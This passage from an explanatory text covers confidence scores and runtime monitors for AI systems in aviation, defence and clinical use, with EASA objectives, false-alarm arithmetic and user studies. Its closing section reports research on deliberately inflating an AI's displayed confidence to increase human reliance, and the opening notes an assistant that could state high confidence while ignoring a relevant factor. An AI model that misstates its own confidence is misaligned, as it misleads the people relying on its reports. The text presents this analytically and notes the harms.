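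Sánchez recommends linking each claim to the document that supports it, so that the person who signs off the answer can check the claim. Neither these links nor the confidence scores would reveal a factor that the assistant ignored, such as the traffic at Hanover. The assistant might leave out the traffic every time and still state 95% confidence, give "Hanover" a high token probability and repeat the answer ten times out of ten.

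## Monitoring confidence and operating conditions during use

A detector can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data, and it gives no score to an aircraft it misses. So operators also need to know whether the system is working in conditions that engineers tested it for. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks designers to build in monitors that check the system's inputs and outputs while it runs, and to prepare operators for the results.

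### EASA's monitoring objectives

Seven objectives cover the steps from the first measurement to the operator's response. The last column shows how a traffic detector might meet them.

| Objective | What the designer has to do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Make the system indicate its confidence in each output, from measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | A score for each track |
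| EXP-05 | Check that inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution | Compare the time of day and the image's brightness with their limits |
| EXP-06 | Check that outputs are within the specified performance limits | Flag a track that moves faster than any aircraft could |
| EXP-07 | Check that confidence is at the specified level | Flag tracks with scores below 0.5 |
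| EXP-08 | Record the results of the three checks | Store each flag with its time and image |
| EXP-18 | Include procedures for the monitors' results in training and instructions | "If the camera warning appears, search the whole sky yourself" |
| EXP-19 | Tell the operator about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | Warn the pilot ten minutes before the evening limit |

EXP-04 to EXP-08 are in the chapter for engineers, which EASA expects to apply at every level of AI. EXP-18 and EXP-19 are in the chapter on human factors. The designer has to connect the two chapters. An engineer can see what is wrong from "Mean brightness 0.91, limit 0.85", but a pilot needs a message such as "Camera dazzled, search ahead".

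EXP-05 mentions distribution as well as range because a system can stay within every limit and still operate mostly in conditions that its tests barely covered, such as the last hour before its evening limit. A monitor can use a single image to check whether conditions are within range, but needs data from many flights to check their distribution.

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) therefore include the range and distribution of each parameter in the ODD. They point out that EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools or methods for meeting them.

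EXP-06 is difficult to meet because nobody knows the right answers during a flight, so a monitor can't measure accuracy directly. It can look for impossible outputs, and it could also compare the detector's outputs with TCAS reports. If TCAS reports a nearby aircraft within the camera's view and the detector repeatedly fails to mark it, the detector is probably missing other aircraft too. This check only works when an aircraft with compatible equipment is close enough to see.

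The recorded results have three uses. The airline can check how safely its crews use the system, the designer can look for gradual changes in the inputs, and investigators can reconstruct an accident. For the first two, EASA wants the data to show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, the inputs and outputs around it, and trends over longer periods. Only accident investigation requires a crash-protected recorder. Investigators may also need voice recordings or pictures of the operator's workstation to find out when communication between the system and the person failed.

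### Measuring the conditions

The simplest monitors compare known quantities with their limits. For Daedalean's detector, Cima and colleagues list altitude, speed, time of day and location. These checks are easy to understand and test, but they cover only what the designers thought to include. They also give little information about what the camera can see, since haze or a dirty lens can spoil the image at a permitted altitude and time of day.

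Image measures fill part of this gap. Cima and colleagues describe three:

- **Brightness** is the average intensity of the pixels. A very high or low value suggests that the image is overexposed or underexposed.
- **Contrast** is the standard deviation of the pixels' grey values, which shows how much they differ from one another.
- **Entropy** measures how random the grey values are, and is higher in images with rich texture.

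Suppose every pixel in one patch of an image has a grey value of 100. In another patch, half the pixels have a value of 50 and half have a value of 150. Both patches have an average brightness of 100, but the contrast is 0 in the first and 50 in the second. A brightness monitor would give the same reading for both, although no aircraft is visible in the first.

Low contrast or entropy can also be harmless. An image of a clear blue sky has little texture, and so does one taken through a fogged lens. Engineers therefore have to choose limits that separate the two, or combine the image measures with other information.

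The monitor should measure the image before any software corrects it. Normalising the colour values, as Daedalean's software does, can bring a dark image to the usual brightness, but it can't restore detail that the camera failed to record. If the monitor measured only the corrected image, it would detect normal brightness and wouldn't flag the image.

### Learned tests for unfamiliar images

A few measures can't describe everything that might be unusual about an image. One tile of Daedalean's camera image has 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. Realistic photographs of the sky are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and nobody can write down rules that identify the realistic ones.

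Engineers can instead train a model to reduce each image to a much shorter list of numbers and compare these lists. If the lists from a flight are distributed differently from those of the test images, the images themselves are also distributed differently. But the images can differ even when the lists match, because the lists may have lost the detail that makes the new images unusual. Cima and colleagues therefore describe such tests as statistical evidence for or against a match, not as a definite yes or no.

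An autoencoder is a neural network that does this reduction and then rebuilds the image from the compressed version. Because the network has learned to rebuild familiar images, a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

This works better for a change that affects the whole image, such as fog, than for a small object. In the earlier example, an aircraft 3 kilometres away fits in a square of 13 by 13 pixels, or 0.06% of the 262,144 pixels in a tile. Even if the autoencoder rebuilt the aircraft badly, the average difference over the tile would hardly change.

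Disagreement between models is another warning sign. Three networks estimating the chance that an object is present might give 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85 for a familiar aircraft, but 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20 for a strange shape. The monitor would flag the second case because the values are far apart. But running three networks takes about three times as much computation as running one, and networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If all three had learned to associate a cone's outline with a helicopter, they could all give a traffic cone a score of 0.9.

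Even a perfect test for unfamiliar images would not be a perfect test for errors. It would flag an aircraft with unusual paintwork even when the detector marks the aircraft correctly. The detector may also miss a dark helicopter against a dark hillside, and the test would not flag the image if the training data contained many such scenes.

A detection rate for these monitors applies only to the kinds of image on which engineers measured it. A test that catches nearly all images with thick fog may miss most unfamiliar objects. Cima and colleagues ask developers to estimate how often out-of-distribution data will go undetected, but developers can do this only for examples they can find or create.

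### When an air traffic assistant's confidence falls

Some systems provide other signals that a monitor could use. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an imagined trial in London's airspace, based on research by the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's air traffic control company. An AI agent recommends turns and changes of altitude, and a controller accepts, modifies or rejects each recommendation.

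The agent learns in simulation, where it earns rewards for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them near their planned routes and avoiding excessive commands. A second network estimates the total reward the agent can expect from the current situation onwards. A sudden fall in this estimate could warn the controller that the situation is getting worse.

The estimate combines safety with efficiency, so a drop does not mean that the agent is about to fail. It could drop when an aircraft has to leave its route, even if all aircraft remain safely apart. The case study concludes that developers would have to compare the estimate with real outcomes before controllers could rely on it.

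The agent also depends on radar and flight plans, which can arrive late or incomplete. An out-of-date flight plan contains normal values, so the problem may not show up in the agent's output or in a simple range check. A monitor could catch this by checking how old the data are.

For systems that work with a person on complex problems, EASA asks designers to distinguish three faults: the system has stopped working, it works but produces inappropriate output, or it could work but its information is unreliable. The distinction matters because a controller may only need to ignore advice about one aircraft after an out-of-date flight plan arrives, but a faulty agent may make all the advice unusable.

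### How many warnings are real

A monitor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. It will flag 90 wrong outputs and 495 right ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false.

| | Outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 90 | 10 |
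| Right | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (15%) are real. An operator who checks them all will find nothing wrong in about five out of six.

The share of flags that mark real errors depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If 10% of outputs were wrong, as might happen in poor light, the same monitor would raise 1,350 flags and two thirds of them would be correct. If only 0.1% were wrong, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. Improving a detector can therefore reduce the share of the monitor's flags that are correct, unless engineers also adjust the monitor.

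People who get many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. Engineers can reduce false alarms by changing the threshold at which the monitor raises a flag, but the monitor will then miss more errors. The table compares three possible thresholds for the same 10,000 outputs.

| Setting | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
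|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 of 100 | 1,980 (20%) | 2,079 | 5% |
| Medium | 90 of 100 | 495 (5%) | 585 | 15% |
| Selective | 60 of 100 | 99 (1%) | 159 | 38% |

If the operator checks every flag, the sensitive setting catches the most errors. But suppose false alarms lead the operator to check only half of the flags at the medium setting, without knowing which are real. They would then catch about 45 errors, compared with 60 if they checked every flag at the selective setting. The selective setting is better if operators would check fewer than two thirds of the flags at the medium setting. Engineers have to observe operators using the monitor to find out how many flags they check, because this can't be worked out from its accuracy alone.

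Whether to flag an output also depends on how much harm errors and checks do. If an unchecked error does 20 times as much harm as a check, a flag is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 20. With a calibrated confidence score, the monitor should then flag every output that scores below 0.95. A check does more harm when the operator is busy, which is a reason to raise fewer minor warnings during landing.

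At ten images a second, a video detector processes 10,000 images in less than 17 minutes. Showing the pilot 585 separate flags in that time would be useless, so the designer might combine flags for the same object or show a flag only after a problem has lasted two seconds. The delay removes brief false alarms, but it uses up two of the 29 seconds before the head-on collision in the earlier example.

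### What a warning is worth

The safety analysis by Cima and colleagues shows how much can depend on a warning. It rates failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The table gives the main ratings for Daedalean's detector as a pilot aid and for a version in an aircraft that flies itself. When the crew has a warning, the rating is the same whether or not another aircraft poses a threat.

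| Failure | Warning, no threat | Warning, threat | No warning, no threat | No warning, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's display stops working | Minor | Minor | Major | Hazardous |
| Pilot's display gives wrong guidance | Minor | Minor | Major | Hazardous |
| Self-flying aircraft loses its traffic alerts | Minor | Hazardous | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

When another aircraft poses a threat, a warning lowers the rating by two steps for a pilot but by only one for the self-flying aircraft. The pilot can look out of the window, whereas the automatic system may have no other way to find the other aircraft.

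The "minor" rating assumes that the crew are ready to look for traffic and that the aircraft's flight manual will contain a procedure for the failure. EXP-18 essentially requires such a procedure. Without one, a pilot who sees "Traffic detection unavailable" might not know whether to turn back, slow down or look out more.

Cima and colleagues also treat unnecessary alerts as a hazard. If the system failed to switch off its output below 300 feet, vehicles and aircraft on the ground could trigger alerts during take-off or landing. They rate this failure as major because it would add to the crew's work at a critical time. A monitor that raises too many false alarms during landing could cause a similar problem.

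The zoomed picture of a target could show the wrong part of the sky, with no aircraft in it. The analysis rates this as minor, on the assumption that the picture is optional and does not affect the pilot's decisions about avoiding traffic. This rating is hard to reconcile with the same report's advice to use the picture to confirm detections. A pilot who follows that advice might see empty sky and dismiss a real aircraft. The picture therefore needs its own check, for example that its position in the image matches the track.

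### A monitor as complex as the system

Some engineers hope to use a neural network without proving much about it, by adding a simpler and more trustworthy monitor. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes a design in which a switch transfers control to a simple backup system when the monitor finds a problem. EASA does not accept the standard as a way to meet its rules.

Cima and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centre line while taxiing. The monitor can stop the aircraft in three cases:

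- satellite and inertial navigation show that it is too far off course;
- a conventional image-processing program finds the line in a clearly different place;
- an autoencoder classifies the camera images as unfamiliar.

They raise several objections to relying on this design in general. The backup may have no simple safe action. For example, stopping could be dangerous on an active runway. Switching between the two systems can also introduce new faults. Most importantly, the monitor may have to solve the same problem as the network. To flag an aircraft that a traffic detector has missed, a monitor would have to find that aircraft itself. If engineers can build a monitor that does this reliably, they might do better to add its abilities to the detector.

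Even a perfect monitor would not make up for a poor detector. If the detector failed every few minutes, the monitor could report each failure correctly, and the pilot would still have no useful traffic display.

But this objection does not apply equally to every monitor. Checking the time or detecting that the sun has dazzled the camera is much easier than detecting a distant aircraft. These checks can show that the test results no longer apply, though not which detection is wrong. The backup is also simpler in decision support, because the pilot can go back to searching the sky without help.

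Cima and colleagues consider checks for out-of-distribution inputs essential because engineers can predict the network's performance only for inputs like those in its tests. They want the network, tracker and monitor to meet a high standard together. Engineers still have to provide evidence that the network works, and the monitor adds to that evidence.

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (European Defence Agency, 2025) argues that the case for monitoring is stronger in defence than in civil aviation. Operating conditions in civil aviation change slowly and with planning, while a military opponent may change them on purpose, for example by hiding or disguising vehicles. Tests before use can't cover every such trick, so the agency expects checks during use to become more important. But an opponent may also try to deceive the monitor. For example, a disguise that looks familiar would pass a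 test for unfamiliar images.

### A confidence warning on a submarine

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German defence electronics company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows what an operator might see when confidence is too low. Its example is a design concept with sketched screens.

A submarine officer is looking at a panoramic periscope image. The AI system has found three ships and labelled two as civilian, but it can't classify the third as civilian or military. The system marks this ship in red and displays a class-confidence warning. It shows the confidence for both labels and explains that a wrong choice could harm the submarine or civilians.

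The officer clicks "analyse", and the software records the click. The next screen shows a heatmap for each label, along with the ship's distance, course and speed. It also shows that, on this course, a fishing boat would pose a risk of collision and a warship would be predicted to attack. The officer sees that the front of the ship contributed most to the military label, zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon. The ship is a whaler, so the officer orders the submarine to dive out of its way.

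Besides reporting a low number, this warning shows the officer which decision is in doubt, what is at stake and where to look. The officer can easily check the heatmap because they can recognise a harpoon. The recorded click shows that the officer responded to the warning, but not that they understood it.

The scores behind the warning are for individual ship types, but the officer has to decide whether the ship is military or civilian, and so needs the total for each group. In HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's technical example, the highest score is 28% for "training ship", which they count as more or less civilian, followed by 20% for "patrol boat", a military type. If the scores for all types add up to 100%, the other types share the remaining 52%. The military total could then be anywhere from 20% to 72%, depending on which of these types are military.

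The concept also relies on the network giving low scores to a type of ship it was not trained on. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suppose that the training data contained no whalers, and treat the whaler's similar, low scores as a sign that the system can report its own uncertainty. This works in their example, but not when an unfamiliar object gets a high score. If the whaler had scored 90% as a patrol boat, a monitor that checked only confidence would not have warned the officer. A separate test for unfamiliar images would provide another chance to detect the problem.

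### The person as the backup

All these warnings depend on someone being ready to respond. The European Defence Agency notes that designers often use the human as the main backup when technology fails, and asks designers to check whether people can do this job. Its human-factors requirements include modelling normal conditions, such as boredom, fatigue and breaks, as well as failures such as a lost connection or a cyberattack. Operators should also train often enough to keep their skills.

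When a monitor rarely raises an alarm, a controller who has accepted good advice for hours may have lost track of the traffic by the time a warning appears. The air traffic case study describes this risk even though the controller in it keeps full authority. More explanations might keep the controller involved, but reading them takes attention away from the traffic.

The agency also requires displays to make clear who is in control, and systems to be observable, predictable, explainable and directable. "Directable" means that the person can change what the system does.

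The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) applies these ideas to an armed drone in a separate case study. An operator wants to stop an enemy vehicle, but jamming may cut her connection before the drone reaches it. She can steer the drone herself or let its AI system complete the attack. The vehicles are moving fast and raising dust, which may make the target hard for the AI to track. The AI also can't distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones, because both sides use similar equipment.

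She chooses the automatic mode with little information about whether it will work. The case study suggests giving the operator an estimate of the drone's chance of tracking and hitting the target in the current conditions, without overloading her with detail. A score for how clearly the vehicle appears on camera would not be enough, since the dust could get worse before the drone arrives.

She would also need to know from training what the drone does if it loses the target, such as whether it looks for the same vehicle or chooses another. In the scenario, the video stops several hundred metres before the drone reaches the vehicle. After that she can't see a warning or call off the attack, so the system must give her the estimate before she hands over control.

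## How people use a displayed confidence score

If a confidence score is calibrated, an operator's best decision depends on the score and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In experiments, people respond to confidence scores, but responding to them doesn't always improve their decisions.

### When a low score is reason enough to act

Suppose a traffic display shows a calibrated probability *p* that an aircraft is ahead, and the pilot has to decide whether to turn. An unnecessary turn does harm *F*, and failing to turn away from a real aircraft does harm *M* on average. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* if the pilot turns and *pM* if the pilot holds course, so turning is better when:

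*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for turning is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. At a score of 0.2, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for holding course and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for turning, so the pilot should turn even though four in five such detections are false.

| Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the score is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 |
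| 3 times | 0.25 |
| 9 times | 0.1 |
| 99 times | 0.01 |

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a couple who may well move their outdoor wedding indoors if the chance of rain is 30%, even though a dry day is more likely.

The score needed to justify an action depends on the action. Looking out of the window does much less harm than an unnecessary turn, so a score of 0.05 might be a reason to look but not to turn. A designer who hides every detection below 0.5 takes both choices away from the pilot and in effect treats a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful.

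Pilots also have to combine the score with what they see. Suppose the score is 0.6 and the pilot sees nothing. If pilots spot half of the real aircraft at that distance, then of 100 such detections, 30 are real aircraft that the pilot misses and 40 are false. The chance that an aircraft is there is still 30/70, or about 0.43, well above 0.1.

In combat identification, acting on a wrong output can be worse than ignoring a correct one. Some systems use a device on a soldier's rifle that signals transponders on the helmets of friendly soldiers and reports "unknown" if none replies. Suppose shooting a friend is four times as harmful as failing to shoot an enemy, so the soldier should be at least 80% sure before shooting. Suppose also that one in ten friendly transponders fails and no civilians are present. Among 50 enemies and 50 friends, the device reports "unknown" for 50 enemies and 5 friends,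 so 91% of the unknowns are enemies. Among 10 enemies and 90 friends, it reports "unknown" for 10 enemies and 9 friends, so only 53% are enemies, below the 80% threshold. The soldier can't tell which situation applies from the word "unknown" alone.

### Pilots with an icing aid

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail. Each calls for a different response, and the wrong one can make a stall worse. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's condition, and nine had a display of commands to follow. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display.

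Pilots who use a decision aid need to know when to doubt it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether continually updated information about the aid's confidence would help them do this. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural network-based aid to detect and handle icing. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw the updated confidence information.

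The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. This last result suggests that confidence information can still help after the first decision, because a pilot who knows the aid's confidence was low has a reason to try something else.

The display showed both the current confidence and how it had changed, so the experiment does not show whether adding the trend helped more than showing the latest value alone. The experiment also compared this display with one that gave a single overall figure, not with one that gave no information about reliability.

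People's view of an aid can also affect how they respond to its score. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people advice in a target detection task. The advice came from an "expert" or "novice" aid with a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%. People were more willing to follow the highly confident expert. If both aids' scores were calibrated, however, advice given with 75% confidence would be equally likely to be correct from either aid.

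### Better-placed trust, but no better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and had help from a model that was right 84% of the time. Some also saw a message saying that the model was correct "*N* times out of 10" on similar people. Workers earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

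When people saw the model's confidence score, their trust followed its confidence more closely, even when they had to choose whether to hand the decision to the model without seeing its answer. But the score did not make the final decisions more accurate.

People might, for example, follow the AI when its confidence score is high and use their own judgement when it is low.

| | Cases | AI right | Person right, with the same facts | Person right, with extra knowledge |
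|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 | 72 | 68 | 68 |
| Low score | 20 | 12 | 12 | 16 |

The AI alone gets 84 cases right. If a person uses the score sensibly but has only the same facts as the AI, the total is still 72 + 12 = 84, because the cases that are hard for the AI are just as hard for the person. If the person also has extra knowledge, the total rises to 72 + 16 = 88.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy gave some workers an extra fact, the person's marital status, which they withheld from a second version of the model. That version was still right 83% of the time, so workers probably had few errors to correct with the extra fact. Each of the eight combinations of conditions also had only nine workers, too few to detect a small improvement in accuracy.

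A pilot is better placed in one respect, because looking out of the window provides information that the detector doesn't have, at least when the aircraft is close enough to see. In haze or darkness, the pilot may see no better than the camera, and a low score is then a reason to doubt the detector but gives the pilot nothing better to rely on.

### Does calibrating the score change what people do?

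Nizri and colleagues tested whether people act differently when confidence scores are calibrated. They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans.

In the rain experiment, 150 online workers rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 others rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, before and after seeing the prediction. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. People trusted the calibrated scores no more than the original ones, and what they said they would do followed both kinds of score about equally closely.

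This result is less surprising than it sounds, because nobody can detect an average error of six to nine percentage points from 20 outcomes. Calibration still matters, because if people respond to a score of 0.9 in the same way whether or not it is accurate, an inaccurate 0.9 will mislead them.

Nizri and colleagues also tested a further correction, based on prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is:

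*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, a displayed 0.9 feels like 0.79 and a displayed 0.1 feels like 0.17. The researchers therefore adjusted the calibrated scores in the opposite direction before showing them. People's actions then followed the scores significantly more closely than with calibration alone in both experiments, but their stated trust did not change.

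People can follow a displayed score more closely without making better decisions. The researchers' formula converts a true probability of 0.1 to a displayed score of about 0.05. Someone who judges by feel may respond better to that number, but a pilot who has learned to act on scores above 0.1 would ignore a detection with a true probability of 0.15, because it would appear as about 0.09.

### Learning to correct a misleading score

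People can learn to correct a misleading score if they find out often enough whether the system was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the answer was correct and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them.

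The AI was right half the time in all four groups. In three groups, higher scores meant that the AI was more likely to be right, but these groups differed in the score above which the AI was worth believing. In the fourth, higher scores meant it was more likely to be wrong. The table shows how often participants judged the AI's answers correctly.

| Scores | Best rule | First 10 rounds | Last 10 of 50 rounds |
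|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe scores above 0.5 | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe scores above 0.75 | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe scores above 0.25 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe scores below 0.5 | 42% | 69% |

Overconfident scores misled people at first, when they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but by the end they accepted only 19%. Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people shown reversed scores were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of the people in each of the other groups.

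Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a simple model. If *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that a person reads into it, then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is their sensitivity to the score. At a score of 50%, the last term is 0, so only *b* matters. At first, people treated a 50% score as if it were about 65%. After 50 rounds, by the model's estimate, they treated it as about 13% if the AI was overconfident and 92% if it was underconfident. With reversed scores, people had to make *w* negative, and many never did.

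The task was unusually good for learning. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that someone using the best rule could have been right 97% of the time. Participants saw about 25 errors in roughly nine minutes. Pilots get much less feedback in flight. Instructors could provide similar practice in a simulator, but pilots would have to repeat the practice whenever an update changed the scores.

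### Clinicians and low scores

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 healthcare professionals, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images. The AI system classified each image as healthy, benign or malignant and was right 81% of the time. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its probabilities as well. In two later stages, the system also marked the suspected tumour. Each stage had ten images.

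When the highest probability was below 90%, the clinicians trusted the AI less than when it gave no score (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, *p* = 0.023), agreed with it less and took about 50% longer. Scores of 90% or more did not significantly change trust (*p* = 0.169), agreement or time.

Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high scores substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance. Their evidence for over-reliance is that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores (*p* = 0.020). The estimated drop with low scores was larger, at 8.7 points, but not significant, so the results give little reason to think that high scores in particular are the problem.

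The clinicians always saw the diagnoses without scores first, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the comparison. The images with low scores may have been harder, which would explain some of the extra time.

If low scores do make people more careful, they are useful to a doctor who can examine the image again. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) studied non-experts in a fact-checking task where they could easily inspect the evidence behind the AI's verdict. They consistently used this evidence whether or not the AI was certain. A score can help people decide what to check, but they still need to check the evidence.

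### Percentages, categories, trends, ranges and colours

Designers can show the same level of confidence in several ways. Google PAIR's design guide *Explainability + Trust* recommends first finding out whether showing confidence helps people make decisions, then choosing a form based on how they should use the information.

| Format | Example on a traffic display | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
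| Percentage | "20%" | People may not know whether this is high or low for the task |
| Frequency | "Right 2 times in 10" | Takes more space and time to read |
| Category | "Possible aircraft" | The designer has to choose the cut-offs |
| Ranked alternatives | "Bird, or fixed-wing aircraft" | Does not show how far apart the alternatives are |
| Trend | A line showing the last few seconds | People may watch the line instead of the sky |
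| Range | "Distance 2 to 4 km" | People may misread its width |
| Colour | An amber symbol | The colour may already mean something else |

Of these, only a **percentage** and a frequency, which contains the same information, let an operator compare confidence directly with a threshold such as 0.1. But small differences may have no practical meaning. Google PAIR asks what a user should do differently at 85.8% and at 87%. Percentages also don't always help with difficult cases. Nizri and colleagues describe an experiment by Barbosa and colleagues in which people saw probabilities with an AI's labels for ambiguous animal photographs. The probabilities did not significantly improve how well people's trust matched the AI's performance, and sometimes made people more sceptical.

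Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose frequencies because earlier research suggested that people understand them better than probabilities. A skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues provides some support for this, as people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when they saw the uncertainty as a frequency.

**Categories** are quick to read, and Google PAIR advises designers to make clear what people should do in each one, so the cut-offs should match the action thresholds. If a pilot should look when the score reaches 0.01 and turn when it reaches 0.1, a "low" category for everything below 0.5 would combine detections to ignore, check and avoid. "Look" and "turn" would be more useful labels, but they are close to commands, and commands did the most harm in the icing experiment when the aid was wrong.

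**Ranked alternatives** can encourage people to use their own judgement, especially when the system is unsure. Showing only the ranking would be dangerous on a traffic display, though, because a pilot should avoid a possible aircraft even if the object is more likely to be a bird.

The best evidence on showing confidence as a range comes from a hospital study. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning system with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom regularly planned shifts. The system forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. One version showed the forecast as a line with nothing else. Another added a shaded band for the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. A wider band meant a less certain forecast, and an information button explained this. A third version also showed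 how earlier forecasts had turned out.

The staff had little trouble finding the days when they needed to change the plan. They did much worse at identifying the days when the forecast was most or least certain. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (1 is perfect), and their confidence in their decisions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Line only | With band | With band and past results |
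|---|---|---|---|
| Days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Least certain absence forecast | not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Most certain demand forecast | not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

The band made people significantly less confident than the line alone (*p* = 0.006), although they identified the days that needed action about as well. Lower confidence may have been appropriate, because the forecasts were uncertain. But many of the staff could not tell which forecasts to doubt, so the band seems to have made them less sure in general. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, and everyone saw the version with past results last.

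The evidence for showing trends in confidence comes from McGuirl and Sarter's experiment. A trend suits a situation that develops over time, such as icing, or a detection that becomes clearer as the aircraft approaches. It is less useful when a score appears only once, as with a recommended airport.

None of these experiments tested **colour** as a way to show confidence. In the diversion study, red made pilots take a harmless wet runway too seriously, so colour can influence decisions. It could also lead users to mistake uncertainty for danger. Red already marks an immediate threat on many traffic displays, but the submarine concept uses it for a ship the system can't classify. A dashed symbol would avoid this conflict.

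### Deliberately inflated scores

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) argues that people may decide better if the AI appears more confident than it is. This challenges the assumption, made throughout the discussion so far, that an accurate score is the best one to show.

Online participants in the study answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a comment was sarcastic or which city a photograph showed. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. They knew the advice was right about 80% of the time, but did not find out which answers were correct. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

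People working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task. With the original advice, they were right 74% to 77% of the time. They changed their response only about half the time, so relying more on the advice could have improved their accuracy further.

The researchers then trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice, and used it to choose a new confidence for the AI to display. If *A* is the raw value behind the original score, the new score is:

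*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(*A*)(α|*A*| + β)))

Modifying the displayed confidence never changes which answer the AI recommends. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.80 and 0.8 becomes 0.92. In tests on all four tasks, new participants given the modified advice made more accurate final decisions and were more confident in them.

The benefit is plausible when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises and they use its advice too little. It may not last if the AI gets worse. Suppose a person is right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI in 80. There might be 22 cases in which only the AI is right and 12 in which only the person is. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60, there might be 15 cases in which only the AI is right and 25 in which only the person is. The table shows how many final answers are right if the person switches to the AI's answer in half of these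 cases, or in 80% of them because the AI looks more confident.

| | AI right in 80 cases | AI right in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 70 |
| Switches half the time | 75 | 65 |
| Switches 80% of the time | 78 | 62 |

The inflated score adds three correct answers while the AI works well and costs three when it doesn't.

This experiment also gave participants no feedback on when the AI was wrong. Participants in the dot experiment got that feedback and learned to discount overconfident scores within 50 rounds. Operators who discover that the scores are inflated may discount them too, or stop believing them altogether. Li and Steyvers also cite *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance (2024)* as evidence that miscalibrated confidence makes people perform worse.

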